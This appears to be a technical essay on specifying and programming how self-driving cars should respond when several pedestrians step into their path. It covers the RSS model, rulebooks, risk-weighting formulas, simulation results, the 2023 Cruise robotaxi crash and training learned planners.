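In the three-pedestrian case, the car needs 19.5 m to stop if it does not speed up during the delay. Adding A's half metre gives a safe distance of 20 m. A and B appear at 15 m, so the situation is dangerous from the start and the car has to brake. C, in the opposite lane, adds no constraint unless C's half-metre circle reaches the car's path.

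### Responsibility without ranking the people at risk

RSS compares the car with one other road user at a time. Each comparison sets an upper limit on the car's acceleration, and the car obeys the strictest limit. The limits for A, B and C cannot conflict, because each can only require the car to brake harder. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this depends on writing the rules carefully. If a car also had to speed up whenever another approached quickly from behind, the rules could require it to accelerate and brake at once.

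After a collision, anyone who failed to give the proper response is responsible. An investigator can therefore check whether the car gave the proper response to each pedestrian in turn, without deciding whose injury matters most. None of the formulas include the number of people or the severity of their injuries.

RSS also requires the car to avoid an accident that someone else is causing, if it can do so without causing another. Steering into C would not qualify. The half-metre shift within the lane would probably qualify if it spared B, because the car will hit A anyway. But the shift lowers the available braking from 6 to about 5.9 m/s², so a regulator who set *b* at exactly 6 would accidentally forbid it.

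This way of assigning responsibility leaves out mitigation, because the duty to take evasive action applies only if the action would prevent the collision. If a regulator set *b* at 4 m/s², a car that braked at that rate would hit A and B at 36 km/h instead of 27, yet it would have given its proper response. A requirement to minimise harm has to add that the car must brake as hard as it can even when it cannot stop in time.

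### Assumptions about people the car cannot see

One of the common-sense rules behind RSS is to be careful where visibility is limited. Assuming the worst about every hidden spot would bring traffic to a halt, so the model lets a car rule out "unreasonable" behaviour. For example, the car may assume that a child hidden behind a parked car will not step into its path. On that assumption, driving past the van at 50 km/h breaks no rule, and the car is not responsible for hitting A and B. But the model allows different assumptions for different places, so a regulator could require more caution near a school.

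The engineering association IEEE wrote a standard, IEEE 2846, on what a car may assume about other road users. In slides from shortly before the standard's final approval, IEEE (2022) defines "reasonably foreseeable" as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". For a pedestrian crossing the road, designers have to assume maximum values for speed, rate of turning and response time, but the slides don't give these values.

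The values matter a great deal. Suppose the car leaves 1.5 m between its side and the van. It can be sure of either stopping or getting past if it would cover its stopping distance at its current speed in less time than a person needs to cross that gap. The speeds in the first column come from studies that IEEE lists, and the second column ignores the car's length.

| Fastest movement assumed | Highest speed past the van |
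|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s, average at a crosswalk | 32 km/h |
| 1.8 m/s, fastest walk in a laboratory study | 25 km/h |
| 4.0 m/s, fastest jog in the same study | 5 km/h |

The same list includes a pedestrian running at 12.4 m/s, roughly the top speed of an Olympic sprinter. Designers have to assume a lower maximum speed, and some children will run faster than whichever one they choose.

The slides also set these limits for each road user separately, which can mislead designers about groups. Suppose someone steps out dangerously close on one in 100,000 passes of a parked van. If people stepped out independently, two would do so together on one pass in 10 billion, which a designer might call unforeseeable. But A and B may be walking together, so the pair may be about as likely to step out as one person. C may be a stranger who steps out because of the same arriving bus. Designers should therefore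 estimate how often a whole group steps out, including when its members are reacting to the same thing.

When several people break an assumption together, the duty to brake stays the same, because RSS requires a proper response to everyone the car can see. The case for steering becomes weaker, because if A, B and C have all done what the car assumed nobody would do, there is little reason to assume that C will now stand still or that nobody else will follow.

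### Stating what must hold, and when

Temporal logic is a notation for conditions that must hold at particular times. Many engineers use signal temporal logic, which applies to quantities that change continuously, such as speed and distance. *MakSafe* (2026), which proposes a framework for checking road-safety rules, describes earlier projects that used formal logic to hold cars accountable to traffic law, monitor their compliance, and search for situations in which driving software breaks the law.

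Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, collected 19 driving objectives and expressed most of the ones they describe in this notation. Slightly simplified, their rule against hitting pedestrians and cyclists is

**G** (∀ *j* ∈ *V* : *p*₀ ∩ *pⱼ* = ∅)

This means that at every moment, for every vulnerable road user *j*, the area the car covers and the area *j* covers share no point. The letter G stands for "globally", meaning throughout the period in question. Another operator, F for "eventually", can express a deadline, such as that the brakes reach full force within 0.25 s of a person entering the lane.

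A formula that is only true or false gives the same result for hitting one person at 5 km/h as for hitting three at 50 km/h, so Chang and colleagues score how badly the car breaks each rule. For each vulnerable road user the car hits, they add the kinetic energy the car loses to the kinetic energy the person gains, and the score is the total over everyone hit.

The energy score involves value judgements, although it looks like neutral physics. It adds up harms to different people, which Taurek rejected. It also depends on body mass. At the same impact speed, a 25 kg child gains a third as much energy as a 75 kg adult, so hitting the child counts as much less serious, although children are hardly less fragile. This weighting is hard to defend as a moral principle, and it enters only because energy is easy to compute.

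Chang and colleagues show, using a different rule about keeping clear of other vehicles, that small choices like this affect the result. A path with many slight violations ranks above one with a single large violation if the score is the worst single violation, but the ranking can reverse if the score is the sum of all violations.

### Rulebooks and sets of acceptable actions

Rules often conflict. In one of Chang and colleagues' examples, a scooter rider falls in front of a Waymo car. The car has to break a rule about lanes to follow a rule about protecting people, so it swerves into the next lane and nearly crosses into oncoming traffic.

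*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method for such conflicts developed at the self-driving company nuTonomy. A rulebook is a set of rules, each with a score for how badly an outcome violates it, and a priority order that may leave some pairs of rules unranked. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some rule of higher priority. If two outcomes differ only on an unranked pair of rules and each does better on one of them, the outcomes are incomparable, meaning that neither is at least as good as the other.

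Suppose a rulebook for the three-pedestrian case has only two rules, which are unranked. One requires the car to minimise the total energy transferred to people, and the other forbids it from entering a lane where someone is standing. The energies below assume that each person weighs 75 kg and that the impact brings them up to the car's speed.

| Action | Energy transferred | Enters C's lane |
|---|---|---|
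| Carry on at 50 km/h | 14.5 kJ | No |
| Brake in a straight line | 4.1 kJ | No |
| Ideal swerve, while braking | 2.6 kJ | Yes |

Braking is strictly better than carrying on, because it transfers less energy and does no worse on the lane rule. Braking and swerving are incomparable, since each does better on one rule. An action is acceptable if no available action is strictly better, so the acceptable actions are braking and swerving. This gives an exact meaning to the claim that no single action is correct: the requirement defines a set of acceptable actions, and a car complies by choosing any of them. (Carrying on is also incomparable with swerving, but it remains unacceptable because braking beats it.)

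The set of acceptable actions depends on the situation as well as the rules. If B has only just stepped past the edge of the van, braking with a half-metre shift hits only A, transfers 2.1 kJ and stays out of C's lane. This beats all three actions in the table, so it is the only acceptable action.

Ranking the two rules also gives a single answer. If the lane rule comes first, the car brakes, and if the energy rule comes first, it swerves. Censi and colleagues demonstrated this with vehicles by giving the planner false information that two had appeared about 12 m ahead, one in each lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could not stop in time. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved into the vehicle in the opposite lane, because that path left more room to slow down. When collisions that were its own fault counted as worse, the car, with the same speed and brakes, stayed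 in its lane and hit the vehicle there.

Censi and colleagues argue that national or global regulations should settle questions of safety and liability after public debate, and that engineers should not choose the most important rankings. Manufacturers could then refine the rulebook, for example by ranking rules the regulator left unranked or adding new rules at the bottom. Censi and colleagues prove that such refinements never reverse a preference the regulator has fixed.

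A planner still has to pick one action. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, therefore ranks every rule before searching for the best plan. The resulting plan is also optimal under the original, partly ranked rulebook. An investigator can check that the car's action was in the acceptable set without requiring every manufacturer to choose the same action. Chang and colleagues give up some of this freedom when they reduce a rulebook to a single score, because whenever two actions have different scores, one ranks above the other.

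Another drawback of strict rankings is that a tiny gain on a high-priority rule outweighs any loss on the rules below it. Wongpiromsarn reduces this problem by giving each rule a threshold of acceptable risk, below which further reductions no longer count. This worked in a simulation of merging onto a motorway. It may not help much with A and B, since full braking still leaves them at a risk that few regulators would call acceptable. Above the threshold, even a very small difference in risk would still determine the decision.

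### A sample requirement in four stages

The sample below applies these methods to the three-pedestrian case. Italics mark the value judgements, which a regulator could change while keeping the structure.

1. **Approach.** When the car is about to pass something near its path that could hide a person, it must assume that *someone may step out 10 m ahead*. It must drive slowly enough that full braking would reduce its speed *to 24 km/h or less* before it reached them.
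2. **Braking.** When a person enters the car's lane nearer than its stopping distance, the car must apply *at least 90%* of the available braking within 0.25 s. It must continue until it stops or the lane is clear.
3. **Steering.** While braking, the car *may* steer within its lane to avoid someone if this raises the impact speed for anyone else *by no more than 1 km/h*. It may enter another lane *only if nobody is in that lane or could reach the car's path there*.
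4. **After contact.** If the car has hit a person, or may have done so, it must stop and alert the emergency services. It must stay where it is, *even if it blocks traffic*, until *a human has confirmed* that nobody is under or against it.

The car would record its speed, braking, steering and detections every hundredth of a second as evidence. The record the EU requires is too coarse to show whether a car met a 0.25 s deadline. Investigators would also need evidence from outside the car, because its log would not include a person its sensors missed.

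The approach rule limits the car to about 41 km/h so that it can stop before it reaches A and B. A car that passes the van at 50 km/h has therefore already broken the requirement. The 24 km/h limit is the speed at which Monfort and Mueller put the risk of serious injury at 10%. Accepting that risk for someone who steps out 10 m ahead, and a higher risk for someone 5 m ahead, means deciding how much delay is justified to protect a pedestrian.

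This rule has to apply before the emergency starts. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a planner that obeys every rule within its planning horizon, the short stretch of future it considers, but takes a traffic sign into account too late to comply with it. A planner that considers only visible pedestrians has the same problem at the van, because it breaks no braking rule until A and B appear.

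If the car arrives at 50 km/h, the remaining rules still apply. It may brake in a straight line, or shift sideways by up to about 0.8 m if this avoids hitting someone. It must not make the ideal swerve, which takes it into C's lane and leaves only 72% of the available braking. Giving up 10% of the braking frees 44% of the grip for steering, so the 90% rule leaves ample room for small corrections. But it would also forbid a sharp swerve into an empty lane, which might have avoided both A and B. This restriction is reasonable while a lag of a tenth of a second can make the swerve fail, but engineers should reconsider it if steering becomes faster.

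The lane rule contains the most contentious judgement, because it protects C however many people are in the car's lane. Anyone who thinks the numbers should count would rewrite it. The word "may" also matters because it makes a small shift optional. If a half-metre shift would have spared B and left A almost no worse off, B could reasonably say the car should have been required to make it. Changing "may" to "must" would give B that protection, but would also require the car to find a gap and rely on it within a fraction of a second.

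### The Cruise collision

A collision in San Francisco shows why a requirement needs to cover what the car does after contact. On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi operated by Cruise ran over a woman, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from an external investigation that Cruise commissioned.

The woman entered a crosswalk against the signal and walked in front of the robotaxi. During the 2.6 s she was in its lane, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because it predicted she would be out of the way in time. She stopped in the next lane, where a human-driven Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi could have avoided her by braking the moment she re-entered its lane, 0.78 s before impact. It sent the braking command about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph.

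The robotaxi stopped 1.78 s after the impact and moved off again 0.05 s later. It had misclassified the frontal collision as a side impact, and it was programmed to pull over after a side impact. It dragged the woman about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, while her legs were visible to one of its cameras. Remote staff connected after the car had started pulling over. It stopped only because it detected a wheel slipping, and it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. The woman survived with severe injuries.

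The investigators identified no hardware or software failure. The car had tracked the woman poorly, but it then carried out a manoeuvre its designers had specified. They had written a rule for leaving the traffic lane but no effective rule for first making sure that nobody was under the car. According to the investigators, an attentive human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and not driven on without checking.

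The half-second delay was twice what the sample requirement's braking rule allows. The requirement's contact rule covers any collision that may have involved a person, so the car would have had to stay where it was even though it misjudged the direction of the impact. Including possible contact matters because the worst mistakes after a collision are likely to happen when the sensors have lost track of someone.

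A car that stays where it stopped can delay an ambulance or cause another crash. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, suggests that Cruise may have programmed the immediate pull-over because the public and city officials had criticised its cars for blocking streets, though the investigators' report gives no such reason. Even so, a remote operator could have checked the video in a minute or two, and blocking the street briefly is much less harmful than dragging someone along the road.

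California suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. Koopman thinks officials may have been reacting less to the collision than to Cruise's failure to tell them clearly about the dragging. This is another reason for a requirement to specify what the car must record and who must receive it.

### Situations nobody wrote a rule for

The most common objection to written rules is that they can never cover every situation. The Cruise collision seems to support this objection, since staff called the sequence of events an "insane hypothetical" during the company's first analysis. Koopman replies that one vehicle throwing a pedestrian into another's path is quite foreseeable. Still, no list of scenarios would include every chain of events.

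Rules can score outcomes instead of listing situations, as they do in the rulebooks of Censi and colleagues. These rulebooks have no separate category for situations in which compliance is impossible. If every option breaks a rule, the planner chooses one that violates the rules least. A rule to minimise the energy transferred to people applies whether they stepped out from behind a van, fell off a scooter or landed in the lane after another collision. Censi and colleagues report that nuTonomy's software used about 15 rules. They estimate that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, including minor ones such as not scaring farm animals, would take about 200.

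This reply works only for harms that the rules measure and the car can detect. The Cruise car had no apparent way of predicting a collision between the Nissan and the woman, and it failed to recognise her under its own chassis. A rule against dragging people would not have helped if the software had not detected anyone there. Designers can partly make up for this with rules that make the car stop and call for help at warning signs, such as an unexplained impact or a pedestrian who vanishes from tracking, even before it has identified what happened.

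## How can risk to several people be weighed in numbers?

A rule to minimise harm is hard to apply before anyone knows what the harm will be. When A and B step out, either of them may have left the lane a second later. Engineers usually deal with this by working out a risk for each person, which is the probability that the car hits them multiplied by the harm they can expect if it does:

*Rᵢ* = *pᵢ* × *Hᵢ*

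Here *pᵢ* is the probability that the car hits person *i* on a given path, and *Hᵢ* is the expected harm, from 0 for no injury to 1 for the worst possible injury. Each path therefore has a list of risks, one for each person, and the planner needs a way to compare the lists.

### Four ways to compare the lists

In this example with invented figures, a car can either brake in a straight line or make the ideal swerve. If it brakes, it has a 0.6 chance of hitting A and the same chance of hitting B, each with a harm of 0.25, and it cannot hit C. If it swerves, it misses A and B but has a 0.8 chance of hitting C, with a harm of 0.30. The two harms are in about the same ratio as the chances of serious injury at 27 and 30 km/h. Multiplying each chance by its harm gives A, B and C risks of 0.15, 0.15 and 0 if the car brakes, and 0, 0 and 0.24 if it swerves.

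A planner could use any of these measures, where *n* is the number of people:

- total risk: *R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *Rₙ*
- highest individual risk: the largest *Rᵢ*
- inequality of risk: the sum of |*Rᵢ* − *Rⱼ*| over every pair of people, divided by the number of pairs, *n*(*n* − 1)/2
- maximum acceptable risk: a fixed limit that no *Rᵢ* may exceed

| Measure | Braking | Swerving | Better path |
|---|---|---|---|
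| Total risk | 0.30 | 0.24 | Swerving |
| Highest individual risk | 0.15 | 0.24 | Braking |
| Inequality of risk | 0.10 | 0.16 | Braking |
| Limit of 0.20 per person | Within it | Over it | Braking |

The limit distinguishes the two paths only if it is between 0.15 and 0.24. Inequality is a poor measure on its own, because a path that gave all three people a risk of 0.24 would have zero inequality, although it would be worse than swerving for A and B and no better for C.

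The result for total risk depends on how likely A and B are to get clear. Braking has the lower total once the chance of hitting each of them falls below 0.48, since 2 × 0.48 × 0.25 = 0.24. If only B's chance of being hit changes, it must fall below 0.36. No change in C's chance can make braking better, because even a certain collision with C gives swerving a total of 0.30, the same as braking. The result for highest individual risk depends on C's chance of being hit, and swerving becomes better if that chance falls below 0.5.

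The half-metre shift within the lane may be better than both other options. Suppose it cuts the chance of hitting B to 0.1 and raises the harm to A from 0.25 to 0.255. The total risk is then about 0.18, and A's risk rises only from 0.150 to 0.153.

### The number of people hit and the chance of hitting anyone

Adding the two probabilities for braking gives 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, which is the expected number of people the car hits, not a probability. In 100 identical emergencies, the car would hit 120 people on average, whether A and B move separately or together.

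The chance of hitting at least one of two pedestrians, A and B, equals the chance of hitting A plus the chance of hitting B, minus the chance of hitting both, because the sum counts that case twice. It therefore depends on how the two pedestrians' movements are related.

| How A and B move | Chance of hitting both | Chance of hitting at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| Always together | 0.60 | 0.60 |
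| As differently as the figures allow | 0.20 | 1.00 |

Swerving has a 0.8 chance of hitting someone. If the requirement is to minimise the chance of hitting anyone, the car should swerve when A and B are strangers who move independently, and brake when they are a parent and child who move together. If the requirement is instead to minimise the expected number of people hit, the car should swerve in every row, because swerving lowers that number by 0.8 to 1.2.

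Separate forecasts for A and B are not enough to calculate the last column. The prediction system could instead generate 1,000 possible futures in which all three people move, and count those in which the car hits somebody.

### A planner that combines several measures

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that combines several of these measures in one cost function. *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) gives a fuller account and more test results.

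Every tenth of a second, the planner generates candidate paths for the next two seconds by combining various sideways positions and final speeds. A neural network then predicts where each detected road user will be, using a map and up to two seconds of past movement. For each moment, it gives the road user's most likely position and a bell-shaped spread of probability around that position. The probability of a collision is the share of this spread falling where the car would be.

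Next, the planner estimates harm as the probability of a serious injury. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted one curve to American crash records for people inside vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists. Both depend mainly on how much the collision changes a person's speed, which depends on the masses involved. When a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian at 27 km/h, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 26 km/h and the car's by about 1 km/h, according to the formula. The planner multiplies the probability of a collision by the harm at each moment and keeps the highest product as that person's risk on that path, because adding the products would count the same collision many times.

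The planner then discards any path the car cannot physically follow, and considers paths that exceed the maximum acceptable risk only if no other path is within that limit. In one of Geisslinger's examples, a car on a rural road with heavy oncoming traffic overtakes a slow scooter when there is no risk limit, and stays behind it when the limit is one in ten million. In the three-pedestrian case, every path would exceed a limit of that size, so the planner would ignore comfort and speed and compare the paths on risk alone. The limit would be more useful before the emergency, but the planner calculates risks only for road users it has detected, so designers would have to include imaginary pedestrians behind the van in the forecast.

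The risk part of the cost is

*w*₁ × average risk + *w*₂ × inequality + *w*₃ × (greatest harm)ᵏ − *w*₁ × average of *rᵢRᵢ*

The first term ranks paths by total risk. The third takes the worst harm anyone could suffer on the path, however unlikely, and the exponent *k* (1 or more) shrinks it to make up for ignoring probability. In the last term, *rᵢ* is a person's responsibility for the danger, from 0 to just under 1, so the planner gives less weight to someone who has broken a traffic rule. If A and B had broken a rule and C had not, any *r* above 0.2 for A and B would be enough to give braking the lower total.

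Finally, the planner picks the cheapest path, follows it for a tenth of a second and starts again.

The invented figures show how the terms combine. With three pedestrians, the list of risks has six entries, because it also includes the car's own risk in each possible collision. The car's three entries are set to zero here because hitting a pedestrian rarely injures anyone in the car. The weights come from a survey Geisslinger ran, *k* is 1, and everyone's responsibility is zero.

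| Term | Weight | Braking | Swerving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Inequality | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Greatest harm | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Weighted cost | | 0.124 | 0.136 |

The car brakes. But with the three extra zeros, braking no longer beats swerving on inequality but ties with it, and adding a single bystander far from any danger would make swerving look more equal than braking. The exponent matters even more, since the car still brakes if *k* is 2 but swerves if *k* is 3.

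### Results from 2,000 simulated scenarios

Geisslinger tested six versions of the planner in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of recorded and hand-made traffic situations. One version ignored risk, a "selfish" one minimised only the car's own risk, three each used a single term of the cost, and one combined all three terms using the survey weights. The figures below are the total harm from all simulated collisions.

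| Planner | The car | Everyone else | Pedestrians and cyclists (part of everyone else) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores risk | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Inequality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Greatest harm only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Combined | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |

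The combined planner more than halved the harm to pedestrians and cyclists compared with the selfish one, while the harm to the car's side rose by only 0.51. Minimising total risk did almost as well for pedestrians and cyclists and slightly better overall, so these results give little reason to add the other two terms. Minimising the greatest harm was nearly as bad as ignoring risk, probably because it treats a severe but very unlikely collision as if it were likely.

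Adding a maximum acceptable risk of one in 100,000 to the combined planner cut total harm further, from 15.21 to 12.00. A stricter limit of one in a million reduced it less, to 12.73. Geisslinger explains that the other road users followed fixed routes and never reacted, so a car that slowed down or stopped could cause more collisions.

The fixed routes also made it impossible to test the responsibility term. Many of the scenarios were deliberately difficult, and the winning planners in a 2023 competition solved only 36% to 50% of CommonRoad's scenarios, so the totals are weak evidence about ordinary traffic. In the earlier tests by Geisslinger and colleagues, which weighted all the terms equally, the harm to other road users was similar under the combined and selfish planners.

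Computation time is another problem in an emergency. On one core of a laptop processor, the prototype needed about 0.1 s for its forecasts and 2.7 ms for each candidate path. With 100 paths, the total is nearly 0.4 s, longer than the 0.25 s delay in the three-pedestrian case. Faster code that evaluated paths in parallel would reduce this time considerably.

### Multiplying severity by the number of people

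Pickering and Burnham's steering controller, which builds on studies Pickering and others published in 2018 and 2019, gives each possible collision a severity level *n* from 1 to 5. The level depends on impact speed for pedestrians, and on how far the front of the car crumples for occupants. The controller then multiplies (*n*!)² by the number of people to get the penalty for a path. The five levels therefore carry penalties of 1, 4, 36, 576 and 14,400 per person, with linear interpolation between them.

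This scale counts one pedestrian hit at 72 km/h as much as sixteen hit at 56 km/h, which is a strong moral claim. Pickering and Burnham chose such a steep scale so that cars would avoid the most severe collisions, but a different scale would have done that too.

In Pickering and Burnham's example, a car must hit either a barrier or pedestrians, and it takes the option with the lower score. An empty car always hits the barrier, which few people would dispute. With two occupants and an initial speed of 20 m/s, hitting the barrier scores 390, hitting one pedestrian scores 238 and hitting two scores 476. The car would therefore steer into a lone pedestrian to protect its occupants, but would hit the barrier to spare two pedestrians. Small differences in score can be confusing. For one occupant and one pedestrian at 16 m/s, Pickering and Burnham write that the car would hit the barrier, although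 their figures give hitting the pedestrian the lower score, 13.4 against 16.0.

At the speeds in the three-pedestrian case, the controller would assign a penalty of about 2.9 to braking, for A and B together, and about 2.0 to swerving, for C, so it would swerve. It treats every collision as certain, so the chance that A and B jump clear does not lower the penalty for braking.

### Work since 2025

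*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) examines whose estimate of risk a planner should use, since two road users can face different risks from the same manoeuvre. When a car overtakes through another driver's blind spot, information about its next move is available to its own planner but not to the other driver. The paper therefore calculates the risk from both sides and compares planners that minimise the car's own risk, the risk to others, or the average of the two.

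The simulations covered 683 scenarios involving junctions, merging and motorway driving. Minimising the average risk, rather than the car's own risk, raised the car's risk by 7% to 9% and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8% to 22%. The planner that considered only other people produced the most risk overall, because it exposed the car to so much danger.

This supports the argument for predictable driving. C has almost no chance of anticipating a sudden swerve, so the swerve is riskier from C's perspective than in the car's own forecast. The size of this effect is uncertain because Tolksdorf and colleagues set other people's uncertainty by hand, as models of how people predict an automated car are still at an early stage.

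They also claim that Geisslinger and colleagues' planner accounts for none of these differences. The claim is correct for uncertainty but overstated for injury, because the planner has separate harm curves for pedestrians and accounts for the masses of both parties.

*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) describes a method that ranks road users by priority and reduces their collision risks in that order, instead of using a weighted sum. A ranking by type of road user could settle a conflict between a pedestrian and a lorry, but not the choice between A, B and C, who are all pedestrians.

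### Who chooses the weights

A formula can make a moral decision look like a technical one. Few people would guess that changing an exponent from 2 to 3 sends the car towards C. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) object in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* that Geisslinger and colleagues' planner takes some ethical principles out of context, and that the principles can directly oppose one another.

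One reply is that every planner distributes risk, even one with no ethical weights. The version that ignored risk caused five times as much harm to pedestrians and cyclists as the combined version, although nobody had decided that these road users mattered less. People can at least challenge explicit weights. Geisslinger and colleagues published their code, and Geisslinger suggests that regulators could require manufacturers to report how they meet ethical requirements.

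Publishing the weights leaves open who should choose them. According to Hölzer (2025) in *Enter Technico*, Paulo and Kirchmair insist in a recent book that the public has to decide whom self-driving cars save. Geisslinger's survey was an attempt to involve the public. Each of its nine questions offered two ways to distribute risk between two people. In one question, the first option gave one person an 80% chance of a harm of 0.6 and left the other unharmed. The second gave one person a 70% chance of a harm of 0.4 and the other a 20% chance of a harm of 1.0. Both options have a total risk of 0.48, so the answer shows whether someone cares more about equal risks or about avoiding the worst injury.

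The final weights are averages from 247 people, whom Geisslinger recruited largely through LinkedIn and the journal article. About four-fifths were men, and most were German. For 81% of them, some set of weights matched all nine answers, compared with about 7% for random answers. This suggests that the three terms capture much of what these people cared about. But their answers varied widely, and Geisslinger accepts that the averages are a compromise between people who disagreed.

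The weights may also have a different effect on the road. The survey used large probabilities and, in effect, an exponent of 1. In ordinary driving, collision probabilities are tiny, so average risk is close to zero, while the greatest harm, which doesn't depend on probability, stays large. The exponent is meant to correct this, but the survey gives no guidance on its value. A manufacturer should therefore publish both its weights and the decisions they produce in a set of standard cases.

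### Errors that fall on particular people

Harm estimates can unintentionally disadvantage some people. Geisslinger and colleagues found that their crash records would have biased the planner against front-seat passengers, so they made the harm model treat both sides of a vehicle alike. They also left out age and sex, which avoids weighing personal characteristics but understates the danger to older people.

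Poor forecasts can have a similar effect. Suppose a 2 m wide car is heading straight for a pedestrian, and the system predicts the person's sideways position with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. The planner calculates a collision probability of about 95%. If the person uses a wheelchair and the system's training data included few wheelchairs, the standard deviation might be 2 m, which lowers the estimate to about 38%. The planner then gives this person less than half the weight, although they are just as likely to be in the way. For someone standing well to one side, the larger standard deviation could instead make the estimate too high.

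Using one harm curve for all pedestrians removes some of these problems but not the forecasting error. Developers can check for this error by comparing predicted and actual movements separately for children, wheelchair users and other groups.

### When the difference is smaller than the error

Small errors in the probabilities could erase the 0.06 advantage of swerving. If each of the three probabilities could be wrong by 0.1, the total for braking lies between 0.25 and 0.35 and the total for swerving between 0.21 and 0.27. These ranges overlap, so either path could be the better one. Swerving is clearly better only if every error is below 0.075, and that accuracy is very hard to achieve when forecasting what someone will do in the next second.

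A sensible response is to brake in a straight line unless another path is better by more than the possible error. Besides Davnall's reasons for braking, having a default makes the car's behaviour more consistent. A planner that recalculates every tenth of a second makes about ten decisions before the car reaches A and B. Without a default, small changes in the forecast could make the car alternate between braking and swerving.

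The default puts the risk from the car's uncertainty on A and B, so the margin should depend on what the alternative does. The car should need less certainty for a half-metre shift that endangers nobody else than for a swerve towards C.

### Offsetting victims under the German rules

Minimising total risk looks like offsetting victims against one another, which the German ethics commission forbids. Geisslinger replies that programmers work with probabilities before anyone knows who will be hurt, and that a program that minimises total risk could be justified if it reduces every road user's risk to the same extent. Geisslinger concludes that the planner meets this condition.

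That argument is weaker for a planner that has already detected three people. The ideal swerve lowers the risks to A and B from 0.15 each to zero but raises C's from zero to 0.24, so it does not reduce everyone's risk equally.

Designers could meet the objection by comparing each person's risk on a path with their risk if the car braked in a straight line. The planner would reject any path that raised someone's risk by more than, say, 0.01, and choose the path with the lowest total risk from the rest. This rule excludes the swerve but keeps the half-metre shift, which raises A's risk by only 0.003. But it would also exclude the swerve if ten people were in the car's lane, which anyone who thinks the number of people at risk should matter will find hard to accept.

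## How is the requirement taught to a learned planner?

In a hand-written planner, a rule such as "reject any path that adds more than 0.01 to someone's risk" is a line of code that anyone can read and dispute. A learned planner's decisions depend on the parameters of a neural network, millions of numbers that training gradually adjusts to improve the output. Designers therefore have to convey the requirement through the examples, rewards or ratings they use in training, all of which reflect somebody's judgement about A, B and C.

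### Goodall's three phases

Goodall suggested in 2014 that designers should combine rules with learning. He compared the problem to automated translation, where programs that learned from examples had outperformed programs built on experts' rules. He thought learning might help with ethics too, because people find it hard to put all their moral rules into words.

In the first phase of his proposal, developers, lawyers, engineers and ethicists would agree on a few rules, for example that injuries are preferable to deaths and that vulnerable road users deserve the most protection. If the rules conflicted or didn't cover a situation, the car would "brake and evade". In the second phase, a neural network would learn from simulations and recordings of crashes and near misses. People would score possible actions as more or less ethical, without the time pressure of a real crash, and the original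 rules would still limit what the network could do. In the third phase, software would translate the network's decisions into ordinary language, so that investigators could find out why a car had behaved badly and correct its behavior.

The first phase would not settle the three-pedestrian case, because braking and swerving cause injuries of similar severity. Goodall wanted a separate safety metric for such ties, perhaps starting from the value-of-life estimates used in medicine. The default of braking and evading supports the half-metre shift, but does not specify whether the car may avoid A and B by endangering C.

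Goodall also expected learning to go wrong in several ways. A network might copy what people do, such as pushing another car into oncoming traffic to save themselves, instead of what they think is right. If its training examples were too narrow, it might learn morals nobody intended. And a manufacturer could hide a preference for its own passengers inside the network, where only long-term crash statistics would reveal it.

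### Copying recorded drivers

The simplest training method is imitation. The network proposes a path from the sensor data of a recorded drive, and training adjusts its parameters to bring that path closer to the one the driver took. Goodall mentions an early Carnegie Mellon University project in which a small network learned to steer from two minutes of human driving. Two minutes was enough because every second of driving contains an example of steering. Emergencies are much rarer, so hardly any of those seconds would show how a driver responds to one.

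In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) estimated how rare difficult situations are by searching 6.4 million miles of Waymo's driving logs for events such as debris on the road, complicated roadworks, and awkward encounters with pedestrians or cyclists. An automatic search picked out 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of them. That is roughly one mile in 3,000 for all difficult situations combined, and several pedestrians stepping out at once must be a tiny fraction of those. The published dataset contains 4,021 recordings of 20 seconds each.

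Most other recordings teach a network little about pedestrians, because so much driving consists of keeping the same speed and direction. *NAVSIM* (2024), which introduces a widely used test for planners, reports that a planner that did only this scored 79% on a large collection of recordings, against 91% for human drivers. *NAVSIM* therefore removes the easy scenes, and the same planner's score falls to 22%. It also removes scenes in which the human driver scored below 80%, partly to ensure that each remaining scene has an acceptable solution. But a driver who is at fault for hitting someone scores zero, so this filter also removes recordings of many failed emergencies, the ones most like the three-pedestrian case.

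A planner could learn the wrong response even from an accurate recording of the case. The reference driver in UN Regulation No. 157 needs 1.15 s to start braking and hits A and B at 50 km/h. A network that copied this driver exactly would learn to hit them at full speed, although an automated car could have started braking after 0.25 s.

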